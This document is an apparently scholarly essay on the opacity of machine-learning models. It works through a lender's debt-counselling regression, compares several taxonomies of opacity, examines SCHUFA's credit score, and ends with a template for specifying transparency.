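Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is itself an output of the network and may leave out how the network reached its answer. MYCIN, a rule system, printed the rules that had produced its advice.

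### What a readable regression leaves out

Even if every part of a model were perfectly labeled, we could still not know what we can learn from the model about the world. Facchini and Termine call a model link-opaque if it gives too little information to explain, predict or control the phenomenon it models. They distinguish three forms, depending on whether the missing information concerns causes, mechanisms or laws.

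Linear regressions can suffer from all three. Suppose the lender offers debt counselling and wants to know whether it works. Of 200 past borrowers, half had recently lost a job, and most of those who sought counselling came from that half:

| | Repaid after counselling | Repaid without counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Had lost a job | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Had not lost a job | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
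| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Assume that, within each half, chance alone decided who took counselling. It then raised repayment by ten points in both groups. But the lender never recorded job losses, so its regression has a single input:

chance = 74 − 8 × counselling

The model is as easy to read as any model could be, and it is accurate about the averages, but someone who took the weight for the effect of counselling might close a service that helps. Job loss is a confounder, which means it affects both the input and the outcome. Unlike the correlated inputs and suppressors that distorted weights earlier, it isn't in the data.

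With job loss included, the regression becomes

chance = 80 − 30 × job loss + 10 × counselling

and the weight now equals the effect. Nothing in either formula shows which of the two deserves a causal reading. The lender has to know, or assume, that job loss leads people both to seek counselling and to default, and that no other common cause is missing. Simply adding more inputs isn't a safe policy either. If counselling works by getting people to set up automatic payments, a regression that includes automatic payments as an input will give counselling a weight near zero.

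Facchini and Termine use a hierarchy of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to describe what is missing. Questions at the first level are about what to expect after an observation. Of borrowers who turn out to have had counselling, 66 percent repay, and the one-input regression predicts this correctly. Questions at the second level are about what would happen after an action. If the lender sent everyone to counselling, 75 percent would repay, but the one-input regression suggests 66 percent. If it sent no one, 65 percent would repay, but the regression suggests 74 percent.

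The third level concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a borrower who lost her job, took counselling and repaid would have defaulted without the counselling. Even the better regression is not enough to determine this. Among 100 people who lost their jobs, counselling raises the number who repay from 50 to 60, but it could do this by preventing 10 defaults and causing none, or by preventing 50 and causing 40.

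A neural network trained on the same single input would also learn 66 and 74 percent. If the lender had assigned counselling at random, both models would have learned the right effect, apart from chance error. Causal opacity therefore depends on how people collected the data and what they know about its origin, so it is not a reason to rank regressions above networks.

### Mechanisms and laws

A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. The weight of +10 for counselling is a correct causal effect, but it doesn't show whether counselling leads people to set up automatic payments, spend less or renegotiate other debts. To find a mechanism, scientists typically break a process into smaller activities and work out which component carries out each one. Facchini and Termine hold that this requires hypotheses that scientists can't infer from observations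 alone.

Ratti gives an example from cancer research. Machine learning models of the genome tend to predict better with more features, but a mechanistic explanation becomes harder to grasp with more parts. He and a co-author concluded that biologists can't translate such a model into a mechanism. Researchers can still use the same model to sort tumours into types, because they can compare the types with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing what the model's parts stand for. Ratti thinks this counts against Humphreys's fear that opaque representations push people out of science, because such representations interfere with only some of science's goals.

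Charles's law relates the volume of a gas to its temperature at constant pressure, and Facchini and Termine accept that a machine could easily learn it from measurements. A linear regression would be enough, because the relationship is a straight line. Gauss's law is a different kind of law because it relates electric charge to the electric field, which nobody can observe directly. Physicists introduced the field to explain how charges act on each other at a distance. Scientists value laws of this kind more because they bring many observations under one account of what exists. A regression can't introduce an electric field unless an analyst supplies it as an input.

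Unlike regressions, networks can construct new quantities in their hidden layers. Boge describes an experiment in which deep networks sorted simulated particle collisions. Physicists usually help such programs by using the raw signals to calculate informative quantities, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. The deep networks did almost as well without this help, while simpler algorithms did much worse. The networks had apparently constructed something equivalent to those quantities.

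The collision experiment illustrates Boge's two dimensions of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises as how a network learns and what it learns. Physicists could guess what the network had learned because they already knew which quantities were useful. With a new phenomenon, they would have no known quantities to guide them, and the network might rely on a pattern that would lead to a discovery if anyone could identify it. Boge thinks this "what-opacity" sets deep learning apart from earlier models. It does set networks apart from linear regressions, but a large forest of decision trees can also exploit combinations of inputs that nobody has named.

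### Complexity or missing evidence

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that not knowing what a network has learned doesn't necessarily prevent people from using it to understand the world. She thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models, and that complexity matters much less.

She starts with a model so simple that its inventor, Thomas Schelling, ran it with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coins stand for two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours belong to the other group, and the moves continue until every coin stays put. The board ends up segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences without discriminatory institutions, but it doesn't show whether real cities became segregated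 that way. Researchers obtained some limited evidence for that only years later. Schelling's model was transparent from the start, but it could explain actual segregation only to the extent that such evidence supported it.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or harmless moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
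- The "deep patient" model predicts dozens of diseases from medical records, including schizophrenia. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suggested that routine check-ups often include the test for diabetes, so the number of tests doesn't help to pick out future patients. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
- The last one guessed from photographs on dating websites which of two people was gay. With five pictures of each person, it was right for 91 percent of pairs of men and 83 percent of pairs of women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network had also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles.

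The opacity is the same in all three cases, but people gain the most understanding in the melanoma case and the least in the sexual orientation case. Sullivan concludes that this difference comes from the evidence for the link. She also argues that people often need only a general idea of how a model works. For example, a climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) without knowing which of several methods it uses.

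Räz and Beisbart reply that the three cases show only that evidence for the link is necessary, not that understanding the network is unnecessary. The comparison with factorials also fails, because a scientist who doesn't know the method still knows exactly which function the program computes. Schelling's rule can be stated in one sentence, but no one has a short description of the function computed by a network that recognises handwritten digits. Even black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels come in about 10²³⁶ versions, and researchers can't always predict how a small change to one of them will affect the network's answer.

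Sullivan argues that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification, can provide sufficient insight. Räz and Beisbart answer that such a map describes the network's behaviour only for one image and others very close to it, and that some widely used methods give similar maps even after researchers have scrambled the network's weights. They grant that people can gain a weak kind of understanding from an opaque network, for example that medical records can be used to predict a disease, but not an explanation of why the disease occurs.

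Sullivan's third case gives them some support. Critics could challenge the link to hormones partly because they knew that the network used grooming and poses. Without that knowledge, they could not have said which link needed evidence. The diabetes case favours Sullivan, though, because the model's errors were enough to raise the suspicion about doctors' decisions without anyone reading its weights.

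In a later paper, *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart argues that to explain a thunderstorm with a weather-predicting network, scientists would have to recast the prediction as an argument. The first premise gives today's measurements, the second states that the weather develops as the network's function specifies, and the conclusion is tomorrow's weather. The second premise contains no recognisable law, cause or mechanism. It may be possible to break it down into assumptions that do, but scientists who have only trained and run the network don't know whether it is. Traditional weather simulations use the equations of fluid motion, so the scientists who build them know that a law is among the premises.

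The loan regression does no better on this test. Its second premise is that borrowers repay as the lender's formula specifies. Everyone can read this premise and see that it is neither a law of nature nor a description of how people come to default. The regression's advantage is that readers can tell at once that the explanation is missing.

Researchers once recovered a physical law from a network. They trained it on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, searched for a formula that matched its internal values, and found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Still, the case shows that scientists can recover a missing law from a network when they have given its parts a meaning in advance.

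In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) give the two problems separate names. They use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, but its predictions about the planets would be wrong. They see no difference in principle between learned and classical models apart from size, and they count simple linear models and shallow trees among those that can have both properties.

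Gambhir and colleagues also claim that a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable, because people must identify something in it before they can connect it to what they know. Facchini and Termine instead treat semantic and link opacity as logically independent, though they accept that the first can cause the second. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gambhir and colleagues require little for partial interpretability. For a fast network that imitates a slow physics simulation, it is enough to test how the network behaves in extreme conditions, and the scientific explanation comes from the original simulation.

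That arrangement depends on how good the simulation is. Astronomers who photograph black holes are considering machine learning to deal with a backlog of data. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can trust an opaque method where other methods provide independent checks. They are concerned instead about the opacity of simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Scientists wrote those simulations from known physics, but don't fully understand why they succeed or fail for this source. Some of the proposed networks would inherit this problem from the simulations.

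### Whether machines can form hypotheses

Facchini and Termine gave a deeper reason for link opacity in 2022. They wrote that identifying causes, mechanisms and the more valuable kind of law requires hypotheses that go beyond the data, and that machine learning systems lack the imagination to form such hypotheses. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, published the same year, also describes machine learning models as driven by data instead of by theory or hypotheses, but counts them among the models that can lead to understanding.

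This is out of date as a general claim about AI. In February 2025 Google presented an "AI co-scientist", a group of language-model programs that propose and criticise research ideas. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain virus-like pieces of DNA came to be in so many species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer was that the pieces attach to the tails of different viruses. The biologists had already found this in experiments but had not yet published it. The system had access to an earlier paper by the same group on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, but its answer was still a hypothesis about a mechanism.

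Another case from 2025 depended more on measurements. Researchers at Google and Yale trained a language model on the activity of genes in single cells. It predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a low level of interferon, a signalling protein, was present. The researchers had not found this effect in the literature, and their laboratory tests on human cells agreed with the prediction. The prediction was about the effect of an intervention, which is the second level of Pearl's hierarchy.

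The 2026 findings about the J-space also fit poorly with the view that a model only correlates inputs with outputs. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model can activate a concept, keep it active and use it for intermediate steps that never appear in the text. Whether this counts as imagination depends on the definition, but forming a hypothesis seems to require an ability of this kind.

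A narrower version of the 2022 claim is still correct. The lender's table without the row for job losses is consistent with counselling either harming or helping borrowers, and no person or machine could tell which is true from that table alone. Language models have other information to use, because they learn from texts that contain many human hypotheses about causes. Beisbart's phrase "explanation in, explanation out" may also apply to them, on a much larger scale.

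A system also doesn't become easier to interpret when it proposes a correct hypothesis. The biologists learned what silmitasertib does from their laboratory tests, and they could have tested the same idea from a colleague who couldn't say how she thought of it.

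## Taxonomies of opacity compared

Someone may be unable to understand a model because it is secret, has too many steps, needs too much computation to produce an answer, or has parts with no known meaning. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to sort these barriers into a single scheme. Their schemes differ largely because they asked different questions.

### Causes, levels, remedies and people

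In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell identifies three causes of opacity: companies and states keep algorithms secret, people lack the technical training to read them, and some algorithms work at a scale that even trained readers cannot understand. She attributes the problem of scale to a mismatch between how machine learning optimises over a huge number of dimensions and how people reason and interpret meaning.

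Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, classifies opacity by the level of the system about which knowledge is missing. A person has functional transparency if she knows which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency if she understands how the code carries it out, and run transparency if she knows what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data used.

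Errors can occur at each level without being visible at the others. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that programmers add without a theoretical reason, until nobody can say exactly which algorithm the program follows. Cosmologists who ran the same model with two standard software packages found coding errors that had gone unnoticed. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and examining the algorithm or the code would not show this.

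Creel wants people to pick the level that matters for their task. In one of her examples, Google researchers had a network generate pictures of what it classified as dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They learned this without working out what any single unit did, and Creel counts it as a gain in run transparency.

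Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, ask what anyone can do about opacity. They think that the right remedy depends on the source, and they distinguish eight:

| Group | Source | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Simplify the model, or explain only the parts that matter |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | Match the model's patterns to human concepts, or coin new ones |
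| Analytical | Missing skills and knowledge | Educate people, or tailor explanations to them |
| Analytical | Missing tools | Develop them, for example ways to visualise a model |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | Find more computing power, time or money, or use a cheaper method |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | Combine the knowledge of several experts, and defer to them |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Document systems, reconstruct them or replace them |
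| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | Change the law, use open-source software, reverse-engineer the system or blow the whistle |

Epistemic dependence means relying on colleagues whose work one can't judge. The example of lost knowledge is COBOL, a 1950s programming language that many businesses still use although the last generation of programmers who learned it is retiring.

Mann and colleagues also suggest an order for diagnosing the source of opacity. An investigator first asks whether someone is hiding the system. If not, she asks whether the relevant experts understand it. If they do, the system is probably opaque to laypeople because they lack skills, knowledge or tools. If the experts don't understand it either, the source must be one that affects them too, such as complexity. Mann and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme with practitioners.

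They leave link opacity off the list because they think it results from complexity combined with foreign representation. The one-input regression on debt counselling in the previous section counts against this, since it was simple and had a plain meaning but still misled readers about whether counselling helps.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who doesn't know why a system reached its output. Opacity is "shallow" if the people affected don't know but the institution that uses the system could find out. A bank creates this kind when it rejects a credit card application and says only that "the system has decided". Opacity is "standard" if the experts don't know either, and Müller considers this kind specific to machine learning. Opacity is "deep" if no expert could ever know.

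Müller is concerned with privacy, and his notion of deep opacity applies to data. People can give informed consent to the use of their data only if someone can tell them what the data might reveal. Nobody can tell them this, because a future method or a combination with another data set may reveal more. For example, a person's nationality usually reveals little about her, but it identifies her if she is the only person in the database with that nationality.

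The three kinds therefore don't form a single scale. Shallow and standard opacity concern the reasons for an output, while deep opacity concerns what someone could learn from a set of records. The lender's file of old loans would be deeply opaque even if the lender had never trained a model on it. An analyst could know everything about a regression trained on that file and still not know what else someone could learn from it.

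Facchini and Termine classify opacity by whether a person is trying to understand the system itself (access opacity), the phenomenon it models (link opacity) or the meaning of what it has learned (semantic opacity). They criticise Burrell and Creel for concentrating on the inner workings of systems, as the received view does. The criticism is unfair to Burrell, because two of her three causes of opacity, secrecy and people's lack of training, aren't inner workings. Facchini and Termine themselves adopt all three causes to explain access opacity.

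Neither scheme has a separate category for what a model reveals about the world. Such a category would have helped Creel when she discussed a political model in which a strong economy predicts that the governing party will be re-elected. She says the model remains opaque until someone explains the connection, but anyone can understand the model, even without understanding why elections turn out that way.

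### Access opacity in detail

For Facchini and Termine, a person has access to an element of a system if she can locate it and tell what role it plays in the whole. She faces access opacity if she has limited access to the elements she would need to explain, predict or control the system's behaviour. Her access may be limited because the designers hid these elements, because she lacks the background to recognise them, or because the system is too complex for her. Complexity here depends on the format of the elements as well as their number.

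The training data can be inaccessible in four ways:

- The owner withholds them, for commercial or ethical reasons.
- They are too numerous and too varied in format for anyone to check.
- The system learned in an open environment, such as the web or a public road, and nobody can establish afterwards which data influenced it.
- Someone has converted them into a form that suits the training procedure but means nothing to the reader, and often nobody can reverse the conversion.

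The training procedure and the learned model are both computations, so people can describe each of them at several levels of abstraction. Facchini and Termine borrow a list of five levels from Fresco and Primiero. (It doesn't apply to the training data, which are a database.) For the loan regression from the first section, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it describes | The loan regression |
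|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | What the system computes | It turns income, debt and late payments into a chance of repayment |
| Design specification | The states it passes through | For the applicant, the total goes from 70 to 90, 78 and back to 70 |
| Algorithm design | The rules for each step | Add 0.5 for every thousand dollars of income, and so on |
| Algorithm implementation | The program | Lines of code, perhaps in COBOL |
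| Algorithm execution | The program running on hardware | One calculation on the bank's computer |

The training procedure has the same five levels, from the instruction to find the weights with the lowest average squared error down to the run that found them. Including the training data, there are eleven places where an investigator can look for access opacity.

Few people need every level of description of an AI system. Facchini and Termine expect a biologist who uses AI to predict cancer to be content with the functional specification. A computer scientist who checks the system's reliability may need the algorithm, the code and even the hardware. A system is opaque to someone who can't access the levels that suit her knowledge and matter for her purposes.

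Creel's run and structural transparency correspond to the two lowest levels, and her functional transparency roughly covers the other three. The finer division is useful when a lender discloses only part of how its system works. An applicant who hears that the lender considers income, debt and late payments knows the functional specification, but she can't check her result without the rules that contain the weights.

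### A simple formula kept secret

Suppose the lender refuses to publish its regression. The applicant learns only that the lender turned her down, while the analyst who built the model knows its four numbers. Under the received view, the model is still transparent because it is a linear regression.

Most of the taxonomies handle this case better. Burrell would attribute the opacity to secrecy, and Müller would call it shallow, because the lender could explain the refusal if it wanted to. Mann and colleagues would diagnose intentional concealment at their first question. Facchini and Termine would say that the applicant faces access opacity of the learned model, caused by the lender's policy.

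Creel's scheme doesn't cover the case because she limits it to opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable creators and users, and expressly sets aside concealment and lack of expertise. The analyst has all three of her kinds of transparency. Creel would presumably agree that the applicant is uninformed, but someone who used her categories alone would find no opacity here.

The formula's simplicity makes it harder to keep secret. A weighted sum of three inputs has one starting value and three weights. Four applicants who compared their records and exact scores could usually calculate all four numbers, provided they knew which inputs the lender uses and that the score is a weighted sum. Mann and colleagues mention COMPAS as an example of reverse engineering, but Rudin disputes ProPublica's reconstruction of it because it assumed a linear formula.

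If the lender published the formula, it would still be opaque to an applicant who couldn't read it. Burrell, Mann and colleagues, and Facchini and Termine would all then attribute the opacity to her lack of skills instead of to secrecy. It is unclear how Müller's scheme would classify her case. In his summary, opacity is shallow if the people affected don't know what the system does, which fits her. But he also describes shallow opacity as the choice of a powerful party that could give a justification, and this lender has given one.

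### SCHUFA before and after its change of method

Mann and colleagues name SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, as a real case of intentional concealment. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Banks, phone companies and online shops use its scores to decide whom to accept as customers.

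The secrecy fits the example well. The federation vzbv complained in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitätsscoring* (2023) that consumers couldn't follow how the stored information had influenced their scores. SCHUFA had introduced a simulator in 2022 to explain its scoring, but Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) judged it superficial. For its older industry scores, SCHUFA names types of data, such as past payment defaults and the length of a person's credit history, without giving their weights. BIIA (2025) reports that the "basic score" consumers received wasn't the number that companies saw.

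It is less clear that the formula was simple. The old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system*. SCHUFA says it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Only logistic regression is on the usual lists of transparent models, so the company may have been hiding more than a simple formula. CRIF's *FAQs about self disclosure* mentions only logistic regression, so that credit bureau is a closer match for the example. SCHUFA also says it has disclosed its methods to the data protection authority, so they were secret from consumers but not from everyone outside the company.

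In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score, which adds up a person's points on twelve criteria to a total between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies now see the same number, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first "completely transparent" score for credit checks. Fiedler reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that people can calculate it themselves. Some of the counting rules are public too. For example, PwC Legal explains that all enquiries within 28 days count as one, so people no longer lose extra points for comparing several loan offers.

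SCHUFA's claim is largely right for anyone who wants to know how the points produce the total, since adding twelve numbers takes a minute. But when vzbv analysed complaints that reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, it found that some people still couldn't understand their scores. These complaints show what people wanted to know, but not how common the problems are, because they were especially striking cases.

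Some people had dropped several grades when the scoring method changed, although their finances had stayed the same. One person with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. Explaining such a drop would require comparing the old calculation with the new one, but the twelve criteria describe only the new one.

Another person asked what their home had to do with their finances. SCHUFA counts how long someone has lived at an address, and the table of points shows how many points a person loses by moving. It doesn't show why people who have moved should be less likely to pay their bills. In Facchini and Termine's terms, SCHUFA has reduced the access opacity of the learned model but left the link opacity in place. MYCIN's tetracycline rule likewise gave readers a clear instruction without explaining the reason for it.

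A third complaint concerned a disputed entry in SCHUFA's data for how long someone had lived at their address. SCHUFA offered to correct the entry only if the person paid for an official certificate, and didn't say where the information came from. Although Creel's scheme excludes secret scores, its category of run transparency covers this case, since it includes the input data of a particular run. Facchini and Termine's scheme has no obvious place for a consumer's own record, which is not part of the training data, the training procedure or the learned model. They could count it as part of the execution, but they describe that level as programs running on hardware.

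Knowing the criteria may not be enough to foresee their effects, either. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, but a 22-year-old complained to a consumer advice centre that the score penalised people for being young, because they have short contracts and have recently moved. Both claims can be true, because one of the criteria is the age of a person's oldest credit card, and nobody aged 22 has had a credit card for 15 years.

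### Where the schemes agree

The table shows how each scheme would classify nine barriers. A dash means that it has no category for the barrier.

| Barrier | Burrell | Creel | Mann and colleagues | Müller | Facchini and Termine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the formula secret | Secrecy | Set aside | Intentional concealment | Shallow | Access |
| The person lacks training | Illiteracy | Set aside | Missing skills and knowledge | Unclear | Access or semantic |
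| The model is too large to follow | Scale | Functional or structural | Complexity | Standard | Access |
| The model's parts have no known meaning | Scale | Functional | Foreign representation | Standard | Semantic |
| An input or the hardware is faulty | – | Run | – | – | Access, at the execution level |
| The model doesn't explain the phenomenon | – | – | Result of two other sources | – | Link |
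| An answer takes too much computing | – | – | Lacking resources | – | – |
| The people who understood the system have left | – | – | Lost knowledge | – | Access, through lack of background |
| Nobody can know what the data may yet reveal | – | – | – | Deep | – |

All five schemes cover the standard example of a black box, a large network with uninterpretable parts. But only two, one by Mann and colleagues and the other by Facchini and Termine, have separate categories for opacity due to the network's size and opacity due to its uninterpretable parts.

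Some of the gaps are deliberate, since Creel wanted to help scientists who build and use complex programs, and Müller wanted to explain a problem with privacy. Mann and colleagues aim for a comprehensive taxonomy, so the gaps in theirs are more serious. Their list would help a SCHUFA customer whose score was secret, but not one whose address was wrong.

### The old comparison returns

Two taxonomies of opacity that were meant to do without baseline models still use them. Mann and colleagues write that opacity can have an objective side, giving the example that a deep neural network is "objectively more opaque than a hand-coded rule-based system". Facchini and Termine begin by attacking such comparisons, but later contrast a rule system with a deep network to explain what a clear meaning is.

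The claim by Mann and colleagues is too broad even by their own list, because hand-written rules can also suffer from complexity, epistemic dependence, lost knowledge and concealment. XCON became hard to maintain although its rules were readable, and a rule system whose authors have all retired may be opaque to everyone. Mann and colleagues also note that a decision tree can have too many nodes to understand. Only foreign representation sets networks apart from hand-written rules in general, because people choose the symbols in a rule, whereas a network learns patterns that nobody chose. The narrower claim that networks are worse in this one respect would have been defensible.

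Facchini and Termine use the comparison differently. They object to examples that take the place of a definition, and they define content opacity themselves. Their rule system only illustrates a format whose content people can grasp, and a labelled map could replace it without changing the definition.

The example is a problem for another of Facchini and Termine's claims, that what counts as opaque depends on the stakeholders. Whether people understand an interpretation, and whether they find it useful, does vary from person to person. But Facchini and Termine also say that the parameters of a deep network have no standard interpretation. If so, the parameters have none for any stakeholder, and the received view is right on this point that opacity can belong to the system.

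People can establish that a barrier exists without comparing the model with another. Humphreys's definition mentions no other system, and a formula is secret or public regardless of how complicated other formulas are. Comparisons become necessary when people want to say how opaque a model is or choose between two models. A lender choosing between a rule list and a network, for example, has to ask which its staff would understand better.

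The opacity of models can be compared without a permanent standard. Barceló and colleagues asked the same questions about each type of model, and the ranking of linear models and decision trees depended on the question. The received view is wrong to use the same few models as the standard for every question.

### Whether the forms of opacity are independent

A taxonomy is easier to use if its categories can occur separately, and Creel claims that hers can. This is plausible for run transparency, since a technician can know the hardware and inputs of a run without understanding the program. It is less plausible for structural transparency, which Creel defines as knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. It is hard to see how someone could know that without knowing what the algorithm is. She argues that a person can step through a program line by line and still not grasp its algorithm.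 But she also says that stepping through a program isn't enough for structural transparency, so this doesn't show that a person can have structural transparency without knowing the algorithm.

Facchini and Termine claim that access, link and semantic opacity are logically independent, meaning that none is definable in terms of another and none is necessary or sufficient for another. Three cases, each with only one of the forms, would establish the part about necessary and sufficient conditions. Suppose an official wants to know only whether debt counselling raises repayment:

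- **Access opacity alone.** A lender assigns counselling at random, fits a regression to the results and publishes the formula, but keeps the program code secret. The official can't inspect the code, but she can read the effect of counselling from the formula.
- **Link opacity alone.** The lender publishes everything about the regression that left out job losses. The official understands it completely and can't tell from it whether counselling works.
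- **Semantic opacity alone.** The lender trains a small network on the randomised results and publishes it. The official can locate every unit and calculate what it contributes, and she finds the effect of counselling by changing that input. Nobody can say what the hidden units mean.

The claim therefore still holds, but the cases of access and semantic opacity work only because the official doesn't need the opaque part. For cases where she does need it, Facchini and Termine write that semantic opacity causes link opacity "whenever" a person can't interpret the levels of the model relevant for understanding the phenomenon. If this is true, semantic opacity at a relevant level is sufficient for link opacity.

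A system is link-opaque if it conveys too little information about the phenomenon, and numbers that a person can't interpret convey no such information to her. The connection therefore follows from the definitions, and nobody needs to observe any models to establish it. This rules out the reply that one causes the other without logically implying it, as heavy rain causes floods.

The connection between access and semantic opacity is looser. Facchini and Termine say only that access opacity "may" cause semantic opacity, and SCHUFA's older scores show that it can occur without it. People could understand what "length of credit history" meant without access to its weight, but they could not work out from that alone how much a longer history improved a score.

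Whether the forms are independent thus depends on whether we fix the person and her purpose. Across all people and purposes, each form can occur alone. But Facchini and Termine hold that opacity is always relative to a person's purposes, and a purpose determines which levels of the model she needs. If she can't interpret those levels, she can't use them to learn about borrowers. But she may be able to interpret them and still not learn about borrowers, as the regression without job losses shows.

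## What a usable notion of transparency must specify

Once we fix a person and her purpose, we can say which forms of opacity a system has for her. But a claim such as "this model is transparent" is still too vague to test. The accounts in the earlier sections suggest what is missing, and together they give a template. A system is transparent

- to a certain person,
- for a certain purpose,
- about a certain element, such as a weight, a rule or the reason for a decision,
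- at a certain level of abstraction,
- within certain resources, such as time, training and computing power,
- as shown by a certain test.

For example, the loan regression is transparent to the refused applicant, who wants to know what would get her a loan. The element is the set of four numbers in the formula, and the level is the rule for each step. She has ten minutes and a calculator. She passes the test if she can find a change, such as an income of $60,000, that would bring her from 70 to 80 percent. The claim can become false if her purpose changes. For instance, she can't learn from the same four numbers whether earning more would actually make her more likely to repay.

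### Who needs to know what

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, works out how the first three parts of the template fit together. He starts from Humphreys's definition and explains the phrase "epistemically relevant", which Humphreys left open. In Zednik's account, an element of a system is epistemically relevant to a person if that person knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the output. People can cite different elements, so the relevant ones differ from person to person.

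Zednik combines a list of six roles around a machine-learning system, drawn up by Tomsett and colleagues, with a set of questions from the vision researcher David Marr. "What" questions concern which outputs go with which inputs, and "why" questions concern which regularity in the world this pattern follows. "How" questions concern the steps from input to output, and "where" questions concern the hardware that carries them out.

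| Role | In the loan case | Main question | Something this person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk who enters the data | What | A date of birth starts with the year |
| Executor | The employee who decides | Why | An output of 0.794 means a high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why | Her low income counted against her |
| Data-subject | A past borrower | Why | Which of his personal data the system has stored |
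| Examiner | A regulator | Why | Whether the system links foreign birth with risk |
| Creator | The engineer | How and where | Which learned categories lie between inputs and output |

Zednik imagines a network that has learned a category much like "foolhardy" and puts an applicant in it because he once fell for a Ponzi scheme. The engineer would need to know about that category to change how the system treats such people. But most of the others can get what they need by looking at how the outputs relate to applicants and borrowers, so opening the black box would not help them much.

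Matching one main question to each role slightly oversimplifies. A refused applicant who wants to apply again has a "what" question, because she needs to know which output a higher income would produce. If she suspects discrimination, she has the regulator's question. Zednik also sets aside differences in training and background between people in the same role. The template therefore specifies the person and the purpose separately.

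### Tests with and without people

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three ways to evaluate interpretability. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do their real job with the system. For example, loan officers might decide on applications with and without an explanation, and researchers would compare their decisions. In a human-grounded evaluation, volunteers do a simplified task, such as guessing what the model will predict. In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of rules in a list, without involving people. Ideally, earlier experiments with people support the use of that measure.

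The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show why the stand-ins need this support, since as few as eight weights made the model's predictions harder to guess. They also show that a test has to match the purpose, because the people who were best at guessing the predictions were no better at noticing when the model was wrong.

A test without people can do more than count if it checks a specific claim about how a system works. Zednik describes one by Hupkes and colleagues, who studied networks that had learned to evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket before using the result, in which case it would hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total from the left, switching signs where the brackets require it, in which case it would hold 6 at that point. Both methods end at −1, so the final answer can't show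 which one the network uses. The researchers trained a second network to read intermediate values from the first one's hidden units, and the values fitted the running total better. This tells an engineer something about the algorithm, but, as Zednik notes, it doesn't show her how to change what the network does.

### Three systems and four purposes

The template lets us compare very different systems without choosing one as the standard. The table uses it to compare the superconductor regression that Sharma and colleagues studied, which has 81 overlapping inputs, DEC's 6,200-rule system XCON, and a large language model such as Kimi K3.

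| Person, purpose and resources | Regression | XCON | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector wants to confirm one output by hand within an hour | Yes, in about 14 minutes | Only with a record of the rules used | No |
| An expert wants to find a claim she can dispute by examining one part | No | Often | Sometimes, with special tools |
| A user wants to know what a slightly different case would produce, and can run the system | Yes | Yes | Yes, though answers may vary |
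| A scientist wants a testable idea about why something happens | Hardly | Hardly | Sometimes |

For the inspector, the element is every calculation behind one output, and the test is whether she gets the same result by repeating them. The usual ranking holds here. At ten seconds per step, she can work through the regression in less than 15 minutes, but she would need 17 hours just to read XCON's rules, and she could not feasibly work through the language model's calculations.

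The regression ranks last for an expert who wants specific claims to dispute. One of its weights means little without the other 80 inputs. An engineer can reject a rule about which parts a computer needs, even if she has to read other rules to find out when it applies. She learns nothing from a single parameter in a language model, but researchers can sometimes identify a feature, such as the one for Texas, and test its label by changing the feature.

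The user who tries out different cases needs only the functional specification, which is the top level of abstraction. All three systems are transparent to her about the cases she tries, so none ranks above the others.

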